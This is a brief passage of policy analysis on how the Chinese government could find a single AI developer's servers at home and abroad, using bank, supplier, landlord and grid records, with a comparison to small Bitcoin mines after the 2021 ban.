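Beijing would have a much easier job finding one developer's machines inside China, because it wouldn't need to estimate a national total. It could question the engineers and order banks, chip suppliers, landlords and the grid companies to search their records for a single customer. It would probably find any group of sites big enough to train a frontier model, but a few servers running a finished model might escape notice for a long time, as many small Bitcoin mines did after the 2021 ban.

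Machines abroad generate the same kinds of records, but foreign banks and landlords hold most of them and don't have to answer Chinese police. Beijing would need help from the host government or from someone at the company. Even then, a landlord may know who pays for the chips without knowing which model is running on them.
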